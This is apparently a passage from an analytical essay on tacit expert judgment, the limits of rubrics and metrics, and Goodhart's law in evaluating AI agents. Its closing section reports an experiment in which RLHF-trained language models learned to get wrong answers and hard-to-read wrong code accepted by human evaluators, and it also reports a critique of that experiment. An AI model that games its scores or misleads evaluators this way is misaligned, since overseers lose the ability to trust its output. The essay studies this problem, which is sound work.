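The overseer's record in these cases is accurate but has little detail. Sometimes the people doing the work also have reasons to mislead the overseer. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) reports a 24-month study of the sales department of a telecommunications company, called TelCo in the paper, based on 77 interviews and 85 hours of observation.

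TelCo's account managers looked after business customers. They stayed on friendly terms with them, sometimes going to football matches together, and tried to learn enough about each customer's plans to know what it might buy and when. They recorded sales opportunities in a shared database, which their bosses used to monitor them. The company required a lead, meaning a possible sale, for every customer in every product range. Any gap appeared in a report as a "white spot", which the account manager had to explain. But some customers had no use for some products. Account managers could record that there was no opportunity, but they had to be sure of it, so some entered a fake lead worth one euro to remove the white spot.

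Salespeople also hid real opportunities. One account manager explained that if he entered a lead at its true value of a million euros, the whole organisation would pressure him, but nobody would ask about it if he entered 100,000. People kept the true figures in private spreadsheets. Some sales managers discussed the real numbers with their staff and put different ones in the database for headquarters.

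A one-euro lead satisfies the metric while only imitating the work it is supposed to measure. Skilled account managers recorded such leads partly to protect their judgment from a crude rule and partly to protect their bonuses. Pachidi and colleagues quote an account manager who said that it helped to report less potential when the goal was a lower sales target. An overseer looking at the database couldn't tell which figures reflected a judgment about the customer and which were meant to influence the target.

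*Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016) shows that the same field study also followed the introduction of analytics. TelCo's data scientists built models that used past data to predict what customers needed. The account managers disliked this way of working, but most did not openly refuse. *Make Way for the Algorithms*, a later paper from the study, describes how they pretended to comply while the data scientists presented the project in a favourable light. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) adds that the data scientists concealed how little the account managers used the models. Management concluded that the new approach worked, adopted it fully and made the account managers redundant.

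Management had no real evidence that the models sold more than the account managers did, and the researchers do not show the reverse. Management relied on apparent use of the system instead of testing whether it helped. Lebovitz and colleagues add that the account managers' half-hearted use also produced data for training the model. An AI agent trained on a company's sales records today could likewise be learning from many one-euro leads.

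*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of what nurses do that a team at the University of Iowa began developing in the late 1980s. Hospital records had tended to leave out much of this work, and the team wanted it to count in research and budgets. The list includes, for example, using humour to help a patient relax or cope with painful feelings. The entry advises the nurse to find out what the patient finds funny and to avoid sensitive subjects. This advice is sensible, but a nurse who follows it still has to notice, for example, that the patient has just had bad news.

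Bowker and Star write that the team wanted nursing to be visible, comparable between hospitals, and still under nurses' control, and that these aims conflicted. A detailed list makes work easier to recognise and study, but it also helps managers time each task or give it to lower-paid staff. So the team had to argue about how much to spell out and how much to leave to nurses' discretion.

The people planning the photocopier company's radios similarly worried that if the radios made technicians more efficient, the company might give them more work, and they resolved that the technicians should keep any time they gained. In Collins's terms, knowledge that people hold back for such reasons is relational. An overseer who asks for it may get more honest answers if she can say how she will use them.

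### Early fieldwork on science with AI

All of these studies predate AI agents, and detailed ethnographies of professionals who work with agents are still scarce. Some fieldwork is under way in science. In *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a Data & Society panel discussion, Nicole Nelson described research on automated laboratories. At the medical school where Nelson works, scientists often ask whether a student can make a difficult technique work "in their hands". Automated laboratories are supposed to make that question unnecessary, but scientists also used it to decide what to believe, because they trusted results from people whose work they knew. Someone who trains a model on data from hundreds of laboratories can't know everyone involved and has to look for signs of quality in the data instead, which Nelson said takes different skills.

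Kristin Branson, a machine-learning researcher on the panel, was less worried about bad data than about how to judge a model's output. Developers train large models on noisy datasets, and the amount of data can make up for the noise. It is fairly clear how to score a system that names bird species, because one can count how often it is right. But scientists now use language models for many purposes they weren't trained for, and often have no agreed way to tell how well the models work.

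Some psychology researchers use language models in place of human participants, and the models behave much as people do in classic experiments, such as games about sharing money. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri argued that this is less impressive than it seems, because psychologists had already spent decades narrowing what participants do, until many were just clicking buttons on a website.

Similarly, with the mammograms, the researchers tried to make the comparison fair by removing the earlier images that radiologists normally use, and the tool then beat the radiologists on what was left. When someone reports that an AI system matches professionals, it helps to check whether the professionals had everything they normally work with.

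### The judgments that recur

Several kinds of judgment recur in these jobs. One is deciding what is relevant, such as which changes in slope to measure or, for the physicists, whether to study the fringe paper. Another is recognising an exception, such as a customer who really has no use for a product. A metric that counts gaps would record that customer as a failure.

Metrics can also miss good timing. One TelCo account manager made a point of contacting customers well before their contracts ended, when they were easier to keep. A count of his calls would show how busy he was but not whether he had called at the right time.

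The right label also depends on who will use it and for what. When Urbanside tested the chest X-ray tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many patients went to the front of the queue. Similarly, radiologists can outline a brain tumour in several ways, and the right one depends on the purpose of the scan.

Practitioners also have to judge when to stop. Radiologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because a patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or gone elsewhere. Radiologists work until they are certain enough for the case at hand, and if a patient sues, they defend themselves by showing that they followed good practice. The Glasgow physicists similarly had to learn that a morning of consistent readings on sapphire was not enough reason to stop.

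The table lists the cases. Its last column classifies each judgment using Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. These classifications are open to interpretation because most of the judgments mix more than one kind.

| Occupation | Judgment | Metric in use | What it misses | Likely kind of tacitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier technicians | What is wrong, and whether the customer is satisfied | Calls taken and closed, time, parts used | Diagnosis through shared stories, and doubts about a repair | Mostly relational |
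| Archaeologists | Which features of the ground matter | Colour chart and coding form | Borderline cases, and where to look in the first place | Collective, with some somatic skill in seeing |
| Police officers | Whether a suspect is a threat | Scale for escalating force | The suspect's side, and whether the force was right at all | Collective |
| Radiologists | What an image shows and what to do next | Agreement with labels | Earlier images, doubt, disagreement and the purpose of the scan | Relational and collective, with some somatic skill in seeing |
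| Funding panels | Which proposals are excellent | Scores and rankings | Different meanings of originality | Collective |
| Account managers | What a customer needs, and when to ask | Leads, their value and white spots | Customers with no need, and opportunities that staff hide | Relational, some of it deliberately withheld |
| Nurses | What a patient needs at this moment | List of interventions | Discretion, and tasks that nurses chose not to spell out | Relational and collective |

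The relational entries are the most promising for improving an AI agent's instructions. A company could collect war stories, record which atlas each radiologist used, or ask for a reason when a customer has no lead. Writing more down would help less with the collective entries.

### How common and how accurate these judgments are

Ethnography can show that a judgment exists and how people make it, but it is a poor way to find out how often metrics miss something important. Each of these researchers studied one or a few workplaces, and researchers tend to write about the moments when the official procedure breaks down more than about routine work. The failure of all five tools at Urbanside also doesn't mean that most medical AI tools fail, because one hospital chose all five and tested them in its own way.

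Watching experts also can't show that their unwritten judgments are accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10 to 20 percent of cases, and that radiologists miss up to 12 percent of breast cancers in the United States at the first mammogram. They also cite research in which the same radiologist gave different readings of bone age at different times. Some of what a label leaves out is therefore error, and experiments on expert judges have found plenty of random disagreement. A skilled person's confidence, like Sergeant Duke's, doesn't help much in telling error from accurate judgment.

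The photocopier technicians' work is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the machine works. In other trades, someone has to find an independent check. For soil colour, *Is It Better to Be Objectively Wrong or Subjectively Right?*, by Bloch, Hosen and colleagues, tested the accuracy and consistency of a digital colour reader. Archaeologists had long suspected that Munsell chart readings varied with the observer, the light and the dampness of the sample. A reliable device could settle a disagreement between two students about the colour of a soil sample, but they would still need someone like Ann to tell them where to dig.

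## How much of a judgment programs and rubrics can capture

Engineers were trying to write down judgments like Ann's long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from large sets of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to work out which bacteria were causing a serious infection and to recommend antibiotics. To get the rules, programmers interviewed specialists, ran the program on cases and went back to the specialists when it gave a bad answer.

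Turning specialists' knowledge into rules for a program took so long that people in the field called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Specialists could explain much of their subject, but the general rules they gave often left out conditions and exceptions they followed in practice. Many of these were discovered only when the program got a case wrong, and a rule added to fix one case could cause an error in another. Expert systems still did useful work on some narrow problems. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one to check that a customer's order contained all the parts of a working computer. It helped that this task had an explicit standard, which was whether the parts fit together.

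### Asking about incidents

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues had a similar difficulty with fire commanders, one of whom told them that he didn't make decisions at all. They developed the critical decision method, which asks experts about real incidents instead of general rules. The expert picks and describes a difficult case in which experience made a difference. The interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline and mark the points where events could have gone differently. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what he expected to happen next, what else he considered and what a novice might have got wrong.

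Klein's best-known example is a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect and he felt something was wrong, so he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The lieutenant attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but going back over the incident turned up two cues. The room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, and the fire had been too quiet. It was burning in the basement, under the floor he was standing on.

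The method suits relational tacit knowledge, but it depends on memory, and an expert may come up with a sensible explanation for a decision she made on other grounds. The cues the lieutenant described fit the physics of a basement fire, but an interviewer can't always check an account so easily.

### Standards built from interviews

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, adapted this family of interview methods to judging AI answers. They work at Forum AI, which developed the approach, so they are evaluating their own product. Interviewers showed senior practitioners AI outputs and asked which cues, comparisons and counterfactuals lay behind their verdicts. After several hundred hours of interviews in various fields, they found that experts tended to follow similar steps. An expert would first decide what kind of answer the question called for, then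 look at how the model had handled the question's premises, check for signs of quality particular to the field, and finally consider whether the answer was sound as a whole.

A small internal group turned the transcripts into written standards with rating scales. Other experts used the standards to label a set of AI answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then adjusted an automated judge to match the labels as closely as they could.

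The first application was to AI answers about the news. The judge rates sources by sorting each citation into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flagging state-controlled outlets. It rates neutrality by following a flowchart that first classifies the question, because balance means something different for a factual question than for a request to argue one side.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the standards on two experts who had not helped write them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and set 0.67 as the minimum. The experts reached 0.83 on the type of source, 0.69 on state control and 0.72 on neutrality, but fell just short, at 0.65, on which way a slanted answer leaned. The automated judge matched the settled labels well. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum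 of 1, was 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality.

So people can apply these standards consistently, and a machine can copy them. It is less clear whether the standards capture how experts would judge without them. For example, one rule counts a model as neutral when it argues one side on request. Two experts who follow that rule will agree that such an answer is neutral, even if both privately find it slanted.

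The same study compared the judge with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that had to write their own rubrics for source quality. The expert-guided judge's rankings of sources were much closer to the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.76, against 0.27 for Claude Code and 0.59 for Codex. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that expert reasoning made the difference. But the guided judge used the experts' categories, and engineers had tuned it on the experts' labels, while the other two saw no labels and had one chance to revise. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of the interviews from the value of the labels. Even the guided judge's correlation with the experts was only 0.37 when it compared the sourcing of whole answers.

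### Rules inferred from what experts do

Another approach is to skip the interview and have a language model study the experts' work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring. They used 700 exchanges in which a child had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step framework, in which the tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it.

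Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of these exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. A typical result was a list of eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They then tested the list against the interview framework in two experiments.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes, using one set of guidance or the other. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human. Replies written with the extracted list scored 0.25 points higher on average than those written with the interview framework. In the second experiment, about 450 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote the replies. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' replies. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview framework,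 and there was no measurable difference with the extracted list.

The paper's title claims more than the results support. The list's advantage over the interview framework was mostly in how caring the replies sounded, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant. Advice to encourage students is easy to follow, and about 60 percent of the replies from novices who had the list opened with something like "Great job". The interview framework mentions encouragement only as one option in a long menu. When the researchers had GPT-4o compress its own findings into three steps, the result was no better than the interview framework, so format accounts for some of the difference. General tips for tutors from a college website did about as well overall as the extracted list, though the list did better on usefulness.

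Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o's replies with the list also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. Those replies may have been better, or the score may measure something other than expertise, since it ranks experts below a model imitating them. Nobody measured whether the children learned more.

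### Measuring what the written version leaves out

Neither of these studies shows how much of the experts' judgment is still missing from the written version. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, which covers seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had already made, such as an editor putting an article on the homepage, a programmer accepting a code change, or readers upvoting a joke. Only about 16 million of these judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals of votes, likes and similar reactions.

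They divide a text's appeal into four parts:

*P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)*

*V* is what programs can check, *A* is what written criteria add, *T* is shared preference that neither captures, and *ε* is noise and personal taste. For a code change, a program can check whether a failing test now passes, and a grader can use a rubric to judge whether the programmer's message explains what changed and why.

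To estimate the parts, they built three predictors of people's verdicts, each with more to go on than the one before:

- The first uses only the results of programs.
- The second also uses rubric scores. A language model reads the text and scores it on each criterion, and a trained model combines the scores.
- The third, the full model, learns directly from the texts and the human verdicts, with or without the criterion scores, whichever works better.

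The verifiability gap is how much better the second predictor does than the first. The articulability gap is how much better the full model does than the second predictor. Of the 42 tasks in the dataset, 28 had a usable full model, and the comparisons between fields are based on those.

The second gap is informative only if the rubrics are good. Spangher and colleagues drew on more than 53,000 criteria published online and used four automatic methods to derive more from texts and verdicts. They turned each criterion into both a program and a rubric question, and revised the wording until scoring became consistent.

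The full model could also learn cues that predict a verdict but have nothing to do with quality. The researchers looked for cues that carry information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and for cues that predict the verdict only because of some other feature. For instance, horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, which would make the first person look like a sign of quality. The researchers also had a language model judge whether each cue measured quality or circumstance. They then deleted the suspect passages, compared texts only with others that shared the cue, or subtracted the cue's effect statistically.

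### One task worked through

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The task is to distinguish stories with many upvotes from the rest. As with the radiology tools, the measure is AUC, which here is the probability that a predictor ranks a random popular story above a random unpopular one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

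Programs alone scored 0.609, programs and rubrics together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so programs captured 37 percent of the full model's improvement over chance, and adding rubrics raised this to 57 percent. The remaining 43 percent, or 0.127, is the articulability gap.

Perhaps the search had simply missed some good criteria. To estimate how much these could add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If most of the fish in the latest net belong to species already on the list, few are probably missing. The bound is

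*missed value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)*

where *G* is how much the search had improved the predictor so far, and *μ* is the share of proposals in the final round that had never come up before. For the stories, *G* was 0.015 and *μ* was 0.367, so the missed criteria should be worth at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would bring programs and rubrics to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. A rare but very valuable criterion could break it, although for the stories that criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best whole round of searching. Spangher and colleagues also checked the bound by cutting seven searches short and seeing what the later rounds added. They write in a footnote that it held at all 30 cut-off points, but the table in their appendix shows it holding at only 18, with 2 more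 borderline. Most failures came early in a search. From the third round on, it held at 13 of 16 points, so the bound is a reasonable guide only for long searches.

Subtracting the effects of 70 suspect cues, such as very short paragraphs, lowered the full model's score on the stories from 0.792 to 0.737, which is still higher than the rubrics scored.

### Which fields have the largest gaps

The table shows a selection of tasks. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the articulability gap as a share of the full model's improvement over chance.

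| Task | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: code change accepted | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Software: votes for an answer | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Maths: votes for an answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Maths: solution takes the official approach | 0.708 | 0.772 | 0.785 | 5% |
| Law: agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
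| Journalism: among the BBC's most-read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| Academia: paper accepted | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 39% |
| Academia: paper highly cited | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Fiction: story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Humour: joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |

The mathematics and software tasks are about which correct or working contributions people prefer, so they belong here even though both fields are standard examples of work that a machine can check. Programs that checked mathematical correctness did little better than chance at predicting which answer the asker would accept. A proof checker can establish that an answer is right, but the asker also has to be able to follow it.

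Spangher and colleagues describe humour inconsistently. Their introduction groups it with fiction and peer review as work in which people can articulate only 61 to 85 percent of the preference, then calls it highly articulable a few lines later. The detailed results support the second description. Across the five humour tasks with a usable full model, programs and rubrics together captured a median of 85 percent, the top of that range. Programs alone captured a median of only 30 percent. So a rubric can describe much of what makes a joke work, such as misleading the listener before the reveal, but it takes a reader to see whether a particular joke does this.

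These percentages are shares of what one trained model could predict, and that model can also miss a lot. For paper acceptance, the average recommendation of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the decision better (AUC 0.881) than the full model did (AUC 0.777).

### Does the gap grow with the number of judges?

Across the 28 tasks, the articulability gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to a verdict (correlation 0.46). Selections by a few experts had the smallest gaps, accept-or-reject decisions had larger ones, and community votes had the largest. Spangher and colleagues say this is consistent with Collins's concept of collective tacit knowledge.

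The correlation is only weak evidence for this, however, because nobody varied the number of judges while keeping the texts the same. As the researchers acknowledge in an appendix, it mostly reflects the difference between crowds, gatekeepers and expert selectors, and those groups differ in many other ways. People in the crowds also see each other's votes.

A large crowd may also contain several groups with different standards. The largest gap in the results, 73 percent, is for predicting which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities devoted to long-form writing and discussion. With one set of weights for all four, programs and rubrics scored 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the score rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Each community's standard was fairly easy to state, and most of the gap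 came from treating the four standards as one. Separate models for subfields did not close the gap in any of eight other tasks, however, so this explanation does not apply generally.

### Other explanations for the gap

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as how much less the rubrics predict than the full model does. They avoid saying that it measures tacit knowledge, and they argue for a tacit explanation only by ruling out others. They also don't separate somatic from collective tacit knowledge.

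The gaps may be due to a weak judge that can't apply good criteria. The researchers tried seven judges from six model families on two tasks. Combining all seven improved the rubric predictor by at most 0.005. Rewriting the questions to suit each judge helped more on paper acceptance, by about 0.05, but the best rubric predictor was still 0.08 below the full model. A weak judge is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps. But stronger judges did get more out of the same criteria, and the strongest alternative judge in the seven-model comparison was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model well behind the best available by late 2026.

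The criteria themselves may be a bigger problem. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and the capture-recapture bound covers only criteria that the automatic search might still have found. A critical decision interview with an experienced fiction editor might produce criteria that no such search would propose. Nobody has yet built standards from interviews, as Forum AI does, and then measured how much of the gap they close.

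Suspect cues are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. On 13 tasks, the researchers subtracted the effect of every suspect cue from the full model's score, which then stayed above the rubrics' score on only three. They argue that this subtracts too much, because it also removes real quality that goes with a cue. A longer story, for example, may also be better. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle what explains most of the smaller gaps. Of the tasks that received both this adjustment and the allowance for missed criteria, only story upvotes and paper citations still had a gap.

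Both of those measure popularity, which depends on more than the text. For the stories, information about when someone posted predicted upvotes better than the full model did, with an AUC of 0.829. The researchers had decided in advance to reject the tacit explanation if timing removed more than half of the gap. Adding timing to the comparison cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, or about 62 percent, but comparing stories posted at similar points in a thread cut it by only about 30 percent. Because only the first calculation passed the threshold, they call the result mixed.

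For citations, they gave the rubric predictor the outcomes of the most similar papers, without adding any criteria. This closed 46 percent of the gap, which suggests that much of the gap reflects a paper's place in its field. The gap was about three times as large for papers from 2019 or earlier as for those from 2022 onwards. Older papers have had longer to gather citations for reasons that don't appear in their text.

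### When words work better than a rubric

Some of what the rubrics missed can be put into words, though not as a list of general criteria. Spangher and colleagues had a language model write a 60-word description of each story without access to readers' votes, then trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. It reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the rubrics. Rewriting the descriptions as plot summaries without praise or criticism barely changed the score.

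A short description of a story keeps most of the information a predictor needs. But nobody has written down how to get from the description to the verdict, which the predictor learned from tens of thousands of examples. Ryle's chess player was in a similar position, because he had been taught maxims but did not know how to apply them.

The researchers asked the language model that scored the rubrics whether a paper would be highly cited. Its answer predicted citations with an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the full set of criteria. The model may have remembered some of the papers from its training. On the stories, the same kind of question did worse than the rubrics. Still, an overseer who uses a model to score a rubric should also ask it for an overall verdict and look closely at cases where the two differ.

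Two people also read the texts that the full model rated much higher than the rubrics did. They noticed clear writing, a twist at the end or a new idea, but often found it hard to describe these qualities in more detail. "Is it original?" is easy to put in a rubric, but answering it well requires knowing what other people have written.

### What happens when the rubric does the choosing

These gaps matter most when someone uses the scores to pick a winner. Spangher and colleagues took sets of competing texts, such as answers to the same question, and compared the top choices of the rubric predictor and the full model with what people had chosen. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric predictor about which paper people would cite most, and 1.5 times as often for stories.

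They also had language models write new stories and answers, then ranked them with both predictors. The full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the rubric predictor's ranking, while the rubric predictor's top choice was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by the full model therefore sacrificed less on the stated criteria than choosing by the rubric sacrificed on the unstated preferences. For one prompt about a necromancer, the rubric predictor ranked a scene with plenty of dialogue, escalation and payoff above a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice, and the full model ranked them the other way round.

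The researchers liken this to Goodhart's law, but the experiment only compared rankings. No person judged the new texts or trained a model on either score. Some of the asymmetry is also built into the setup, because the full model has information about most of what the rubrics reward, while the rubric predictor has none about what they leave out.

They advise measuring the gap before relying on a rubric, and say to consider leaving the judgment to people where the gap is large. They also speculate that AI may never do well at some of these tasks. The gap doesn't support this, because the predictor that beats the rubrics is itself an AI model.

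Choosing by rubric can lose accuracy even when the gap is small. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, yet choosing by rubric instead of by the full model lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on accepted answers and only 1 on votes. When the leading candidates are close, a small error in the scores can change the winner. An overseer who uses a rubric to choose between an agent's drafts should therefore compare its choices with practitioners' choices on the same sets of drafts, as well as checking how well it scores drafts in general.

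## How work can meet the criteria and still be bad

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about attempts to steer the British economy by measures of the money supply. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to an agent's market reports, they are:

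- Regressional: the score depends partly on quality and partly on other things, such as length, so picking the highest scores also picks for length.
- Extremal: score and quality go together in ordinary reports but come apart in extreme ones. More sources may be a good sign up to 30 and a sign of padding at 400.
- Causal: score and quality go together only because something else produces both. Careful analysts cite more sources, but adding citations to a careless report doesn't make it careful.
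- Adversarial: someone who knows the metric works to satisfy it for their own ends, as TelCo's account managers did with their one-euro leads.

Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to want a high score. The other three can happen to an agent that is simply writing reports.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 market reports and the overseer keeps the one with the highest score. Score and quality each follow a bell curve, and we can measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose also that they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, which means that the expected quality *Q* of a report rises in a straight line with its score *m*:

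*E(Q | m) = 0.5 × m*

Suppose an overseer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 reports, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.5. The top score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, but the expected quality of that report will be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If she could have chosen by quality directly, she would have got a report at about 3.2 on average.

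This is still a good report, better than about 95 percent of what the agent writes. But its score makes it look twice as far above average as it is. The difference grows with the number of reports, from about 0.8 for the best of 10 to 1.25 for the best of 100 and 1.6 for the best of 1,000. The chosen report also has about a 3 percent chance of being worse than average.

In this example, choosing from more reports always helps, though by less than the score suggests. This result depends on the bell curves. Suppose instead that one report in 500 happens to trigger a scoring quirk that adds 10 standard deviations, whatever the report's quality. The top-scoring report of 10 will rarely be one of these, and its expected quality is about 0.75. For the top-scoring report of 100, it is about 1.0. But a batch of 1,000 has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one such report, which will then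 score highest. The winner's expected quality falls to about 0.45, so the overseer would do better to ask for only 10 or 100 reports.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavily optimising a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further does not help achieve the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

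Training resembles this selection repeated many times, so a quirk that affects one report in 500 at the start may affect many more later, even though neither the model nor any person set out to find it.

### When a job has two parts

So far the agent has written its reports the same way regardless of the score, but a metric can also change how someone works. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who might neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

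In a version with two parts, the employee puts effort *t*₁ into the measured part and *t*₂ into the unmeasured part. The employer sees *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise with variance *σ*², and pays a wage of *αx* + *β*. Here *β* is fixed pay and *α* is the bonus rate. If *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the effort costs the employee and *r* is how much she dislikes risk, her job is worth this much to her:

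*αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²*

She does best by choosing her efforts so that *C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each part. In other words, she works on the measured part until more effort costs her as much as the bonus pays. She works on the unmeasured part only until more of it would become a burden. (Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they like it.)

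When the bonus rate rises, the two efforts move together as follows:

*dt₂ / dt₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂*

*C*₂₂ is positive and describes how quickly effort on the unmeasured part becomes tiring. *C*₁₂ describes how much more tiring effort on one part becomes when effort on the other increases. If both parts have to fit into the same working day, *C*₁₂ is positive, so a bigger bonus for the measured part reduces effort on the unmeasured part.

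For example, let *C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 6*t*₁ − 6*t*₂, where the last two terms represent her satisfaction from the work. Suppose a unit of unmeasured effort is worth three times as much to the employer as a unit of measured effort.

| Bonus rate | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value to employer, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

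The employer's records would show output tripling while the value of the work fell by a quarter. Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best bonus rate, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each part:

*α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

In the example, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½, which is negative, so the employer should pay no bonus. The measurement noise *σ*² appears only in the denominator, so measuring the same part more precisely can't turn a harmful bonus into a useful one.

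### What carries over to trained models

A language model in training receives no wage, so the employee's fixed pay and dislike of risk have no obvious counterpart. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whether or not the model knows what the metric is. The closest thing to the employee's enjoyment of her work is what the model learned from human writing before its own work was scored. This learning may lead it to do many unmeasured things well, but a score that ignores those things does nothing to preserve them.

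The most important assumption is that the parts of the work the criteria cover compete with the parts they leave out, which may happen over space in an answer or steps in an agent's budget. An agent that has to source every figure in a ten-page report has less room to explain which finding should stop the project. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalised the idea that leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI uses resources optimally.

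But improving one part of a job can also improve another. Practice at making code pass tests may teach a model to write better code in general. In the equations, *C*₁₂ would then be negative, and rewarding the measured part would improve both. So we can't determine from the equations whether training on tests or rubrics makes the rest of the work worse. We need experiments that measure the score and the quality separately.

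### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model that predicts human verdicts. They also trained a model to write programs, using the two simplest tests for each problem in place of human checking.

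People then judged the outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model produced them before or after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Wen and colleagues compared their judgments with the correct answers.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
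|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on these models' outputs, so they had not become lazier. The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and the wrong programs harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

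Serious problems with this experiment keep it from being a clean demonstration of imitation. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes what Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model, which supplied the training score, was never given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

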